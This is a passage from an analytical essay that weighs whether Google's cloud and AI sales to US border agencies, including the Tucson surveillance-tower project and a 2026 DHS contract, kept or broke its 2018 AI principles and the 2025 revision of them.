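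Google's human-rights promise concerned the purpose of a technology, not the customer's record. Translation software does not have an unlawful purpose just because the agency using it has committed abuses elsewhere. The argument that Google broke its promise is stronger for software that finds people near the border, because an alert can lead directly to their detention. But agents responding to an alert might be rescuing someone in the desert, arresting a smuggler or detaining a person who wants to claim asylum.

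Critics would have done better to rely on Google's promise about overall harm, because they would have needed to show only that the technology's likely harm was too great for its benefits, not that its purpose was unlawful. Google would have had to weigh that harm against the benefits, and there was little independent evidence of what the towers achieved.

### The case against a breach

Google could answer that it had never promised to avoid border surveillance or government customers. It said in the principles that it would continue to work with governments and the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. States commonly surveil their own borders, so a critic would need to show that these towers, or CBP's use of them, violated a particular norm.

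The products were also generic, and the statement of work listed translation as well as the camera. But the strength of this defence depends on what CBP would have done with the camera's images.

| Possible use | What Google would supply | Case under the 2018 list |
|---|---|---|
| Storing tower images | General-purpose storage | Weak, because storage alone involves no Google AI |
| Training a CBP model on AI Platform | General-purpose AI tools | Stronger, though CBP would design the model |
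| Analysing images with Vision AI | A ready-made Google model | Strongest, because Google's AI would pick out people |

All three would still require evidence that the surveillance violated a norm or did more harm than good, and nobody has shown that any of them happened.

The lack of a proven use is a good defence against the claim that Google's AI helped CBP watch migrants, but a weaker one against the claim that Google failed to follow its own procedure, because Google had promised to evaluate *likely* uses. A customer's written plan to use the service with a surveillance camera is good evidence of a likely use, even if the customer later drops the plan.

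Based on the evidence from 2020, the sale itself probably did not break Google's promise to avoid certain applications. Google may have broken its promise to evaluate likely uses, but only its internal records could show whether it did.

### The Tucson project as a later test

Contract documents that The Intercept reported in April 2025 describe a much more specific use of Google Cloud. CBP planned to add machine learning to 50 older towers at six sites in its Tucson Sector in Arizona, with up to 100 cameras. Because the towers came from Elbit, an Israeli defence contractor, the project does not prove that CBP ever used Google Cloud with an Anduril camera, but it is a clearer case for judging whether Google kept its commitments.

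The data would move through the system in three steps:

1. Cameras on the Elbit towers film the border. The project would begin with 100 simultaneous video streams.
2. Software from IBM and Equitus looks for people and vehicles in the video. IBM generally sells its product, Maximo Visual Inspection, for quality control in industry. Equitus markets its Video Sentinel for border surveillance.
3. The resulting metadata and keyframes go to CBP's Google Cloud system, MAGE. Metadata here would be information about the video, such as what the software detected, and keyframes are selected still images.

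The Intercept also reported that Google would host the Equitus software. If so, some of the video would have to reach Google's servers for analysis, not just the results afterwards. The sentence quoted from the document mentions only metadata and keyframes, so it is unclear how much video Google would hold. The project diagram also includes Amazon's cloud, but its role is unexplained.

The Tucson documents are much better evidence of planned border surveillance than the 2020 papers, but weaker evidence of a role for Google's own AI. IBM and Equitus would supply the software that recognised people, while Google would supply the computers and storage. Whether this arrangement broke Google's 2018 principles would depend largely on whether hosting another company's model counted as "deploying" AI. Engineers would usually say that CBP or its contractor was deploying the model, though it would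 be running on Google's machines.

By then, critics had firmer evidence about the surveillance. Dave Maass of EFF told The Intercept that, according to GAO, CBP had failed to implement all six key privacy requirements for its tower programme. This is more relevant than CBP's general record because it concerns the towers. Failing to follow US privacy policy does not necessarily violate an international norm, but it would have given a reviewer good reason to ask questions.

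The project is harder to reconcile with Kurian's 2020 assurance about the southern border, because detecting people as they approach the border is plainly associated with immigration enforcement. Google could still argue it was only renting out servers and not "working on" the project, but most employees would probably find that unconvincing.

The Intercept wrote that Kurian's denial was "certainly" no longer true. This is fair as a description of what CBP was planning, but the documents do not establish that the system was already running.

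### Google's defence that it was "not on the contract"

Jim Kelly, an executive at Google Public Sector, told The Intercept that "Google Cloud is not on the contract". He added that customers and partners could buy the company's off-the-shelf computing, storage and networking products for their own use. Google did not answer the site's specific questions about the project.

Kelly's first point is probably true, but it doesn't settle what Google's role in the project was. CBP could have bought the service through a reseller, as The Intercept concluded, or used a Google Cloud account it already had. Either way, CBP planned to send the output to MAGE, and Google would be running the service even if it hadn't signed the project contract.

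The off-the-shelf defence is stronger, since Google had said that general-purpose tools were one of the things it would consider. Kelly compared buying them to using a mobile network or running one's own computer hardware. These arrangements are very different, because a mobile operator has to keep its network running and can disconnect a customer, while a company that sells a computer usually has no further part in its operation.

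Google Cloud is much like a mobile network in that customers need a continuing connection to the provider. The Intercept noted that CBP would need a constant connection to Google's infrastructure even if it had bought the service from a reseller. It concluded that Google could easily prevent CBP from using the service.

### What Google's terms allowed it to refuse

Under the standard terms that Google Cloud (2020) published on 31 August 2020, the company could end a customer's agreement for any reason with 30 days' written notice. It could suspend the service if a customer broke the acceptable use policy and did not correct the problem within 24 hours of a request. It could also investigate a suspected violation by examining the customer's applications and data.

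CBP bought through Thundercat, so CBP's terms may have differed. Federal contracting rules also generally require contractors to keep performing during a dispute with the government. Cutting the connection would have been technically easy for Google, but the legal position was probably less simple than The Intercept suggested. Refusing a new sale would have been easier than ending an existing one.

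The acceptable use policy gave Google a less certain basis for refusal. The version in force when The Intercept reported the Tucson project prohibited customers from violating other people's legal rights or using the service for any "unlawful, invasive" purpose (Google Cloud, 2023). It did not mention borders or surveillance. Google could have argued that some camera use was invasive, for example if a tower's cameras tracked people through residential streets, but the policy did not define the word. Google Cloud's current policy keeps this wording and expressly covers resellers.

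Google wrote a clearer rule for its Celebrity Recognition feature. Google Cloud's *Service Specific Terms* (2020) prohibited customers from using it for surveillance. According to the progress update, an outside human-rights assessment had warned that customers could misuse the feature this way. The ban also applied to resellers, but only for that feature. Google's terms for AI Platform, which the statement of work mentioned, contained no such limit.

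A similar ban for AI Platform and Vision AI would have made Google's position on the Anduril camera much clearer. It might also have ruled out uses that Google considered acceptable, such as security cameras in a warehouse. Google's actual terms allowed but did not require it to refuse CBP.

### The 2025 rewrite and the direct DHS contract

Google replaced the 2018 principles on 4 February 2025, about two months before The Intercept reported the Tucson project. The new version, *Our AI Principles*, omits both the list of applications Google will not pursue and the promise about surveillance and internationally accepted norms. Google now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, its responsibility to society, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

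Google's 2025 principles still mention human rights, but as something the company's oversight should take into account. Under the 2018 principles, a critic could argue that a border project belonged to a forbidden category. Now the critic has to argue that Google's oversight was inadequate or that the company misjudged the balance of benefits and risks, both of which are harder to prove from outside.

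Google announced the change in *Responsible AI*, explaining that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead its development. It wanted companies and democratic governments to create AI that "supports national security". It also said it would continue to consider whether a project needed custom development or relied on widely available technology. Google therefore kept the distinction behind Kelly's defence but dropped the list that critics had used against the CBP sale.

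The Tucson project is harder to judge because The Intercept did not date the contract documents. If Google or a reseller agreed to supply the project before February 2025, the 2018 list still applied at the time. Google (2026) has since confirmed that the revised principles guide its work.

Google's government business has meanwhile become more direct. In 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

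In September 2026, DHS awarded Google Public Sector a contract worth up to $875.6 million under its Cumulus programme, which buys cloud services for the whole department. Edwards (2026) reported in *Google Public Sector Lands Potential $876M DHS Cumulus Cloud Contract* that the contract has a one-year base period and four option years. DHS will place orders as it needs services. Amazon won a Cumulus contract worth up to $2.6 billion in June.

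For any order under this contract, Google could not say it was "not on the contract". The off-the-shelf defence may also be weaker for some orders, because the contract covers professional services and training as well as standard cloud products. If Google's staff helped an agency fit Google's cloud tools to a surveillance system, the company would be doing the kind of integration work it had distinguished from general-purpose tools in 2018.

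CBP could presumably use the contract, but the award notice does not show what the agency will use it for. The individual orders should be more informative if DHS describes the work in them and releases the descriptions.
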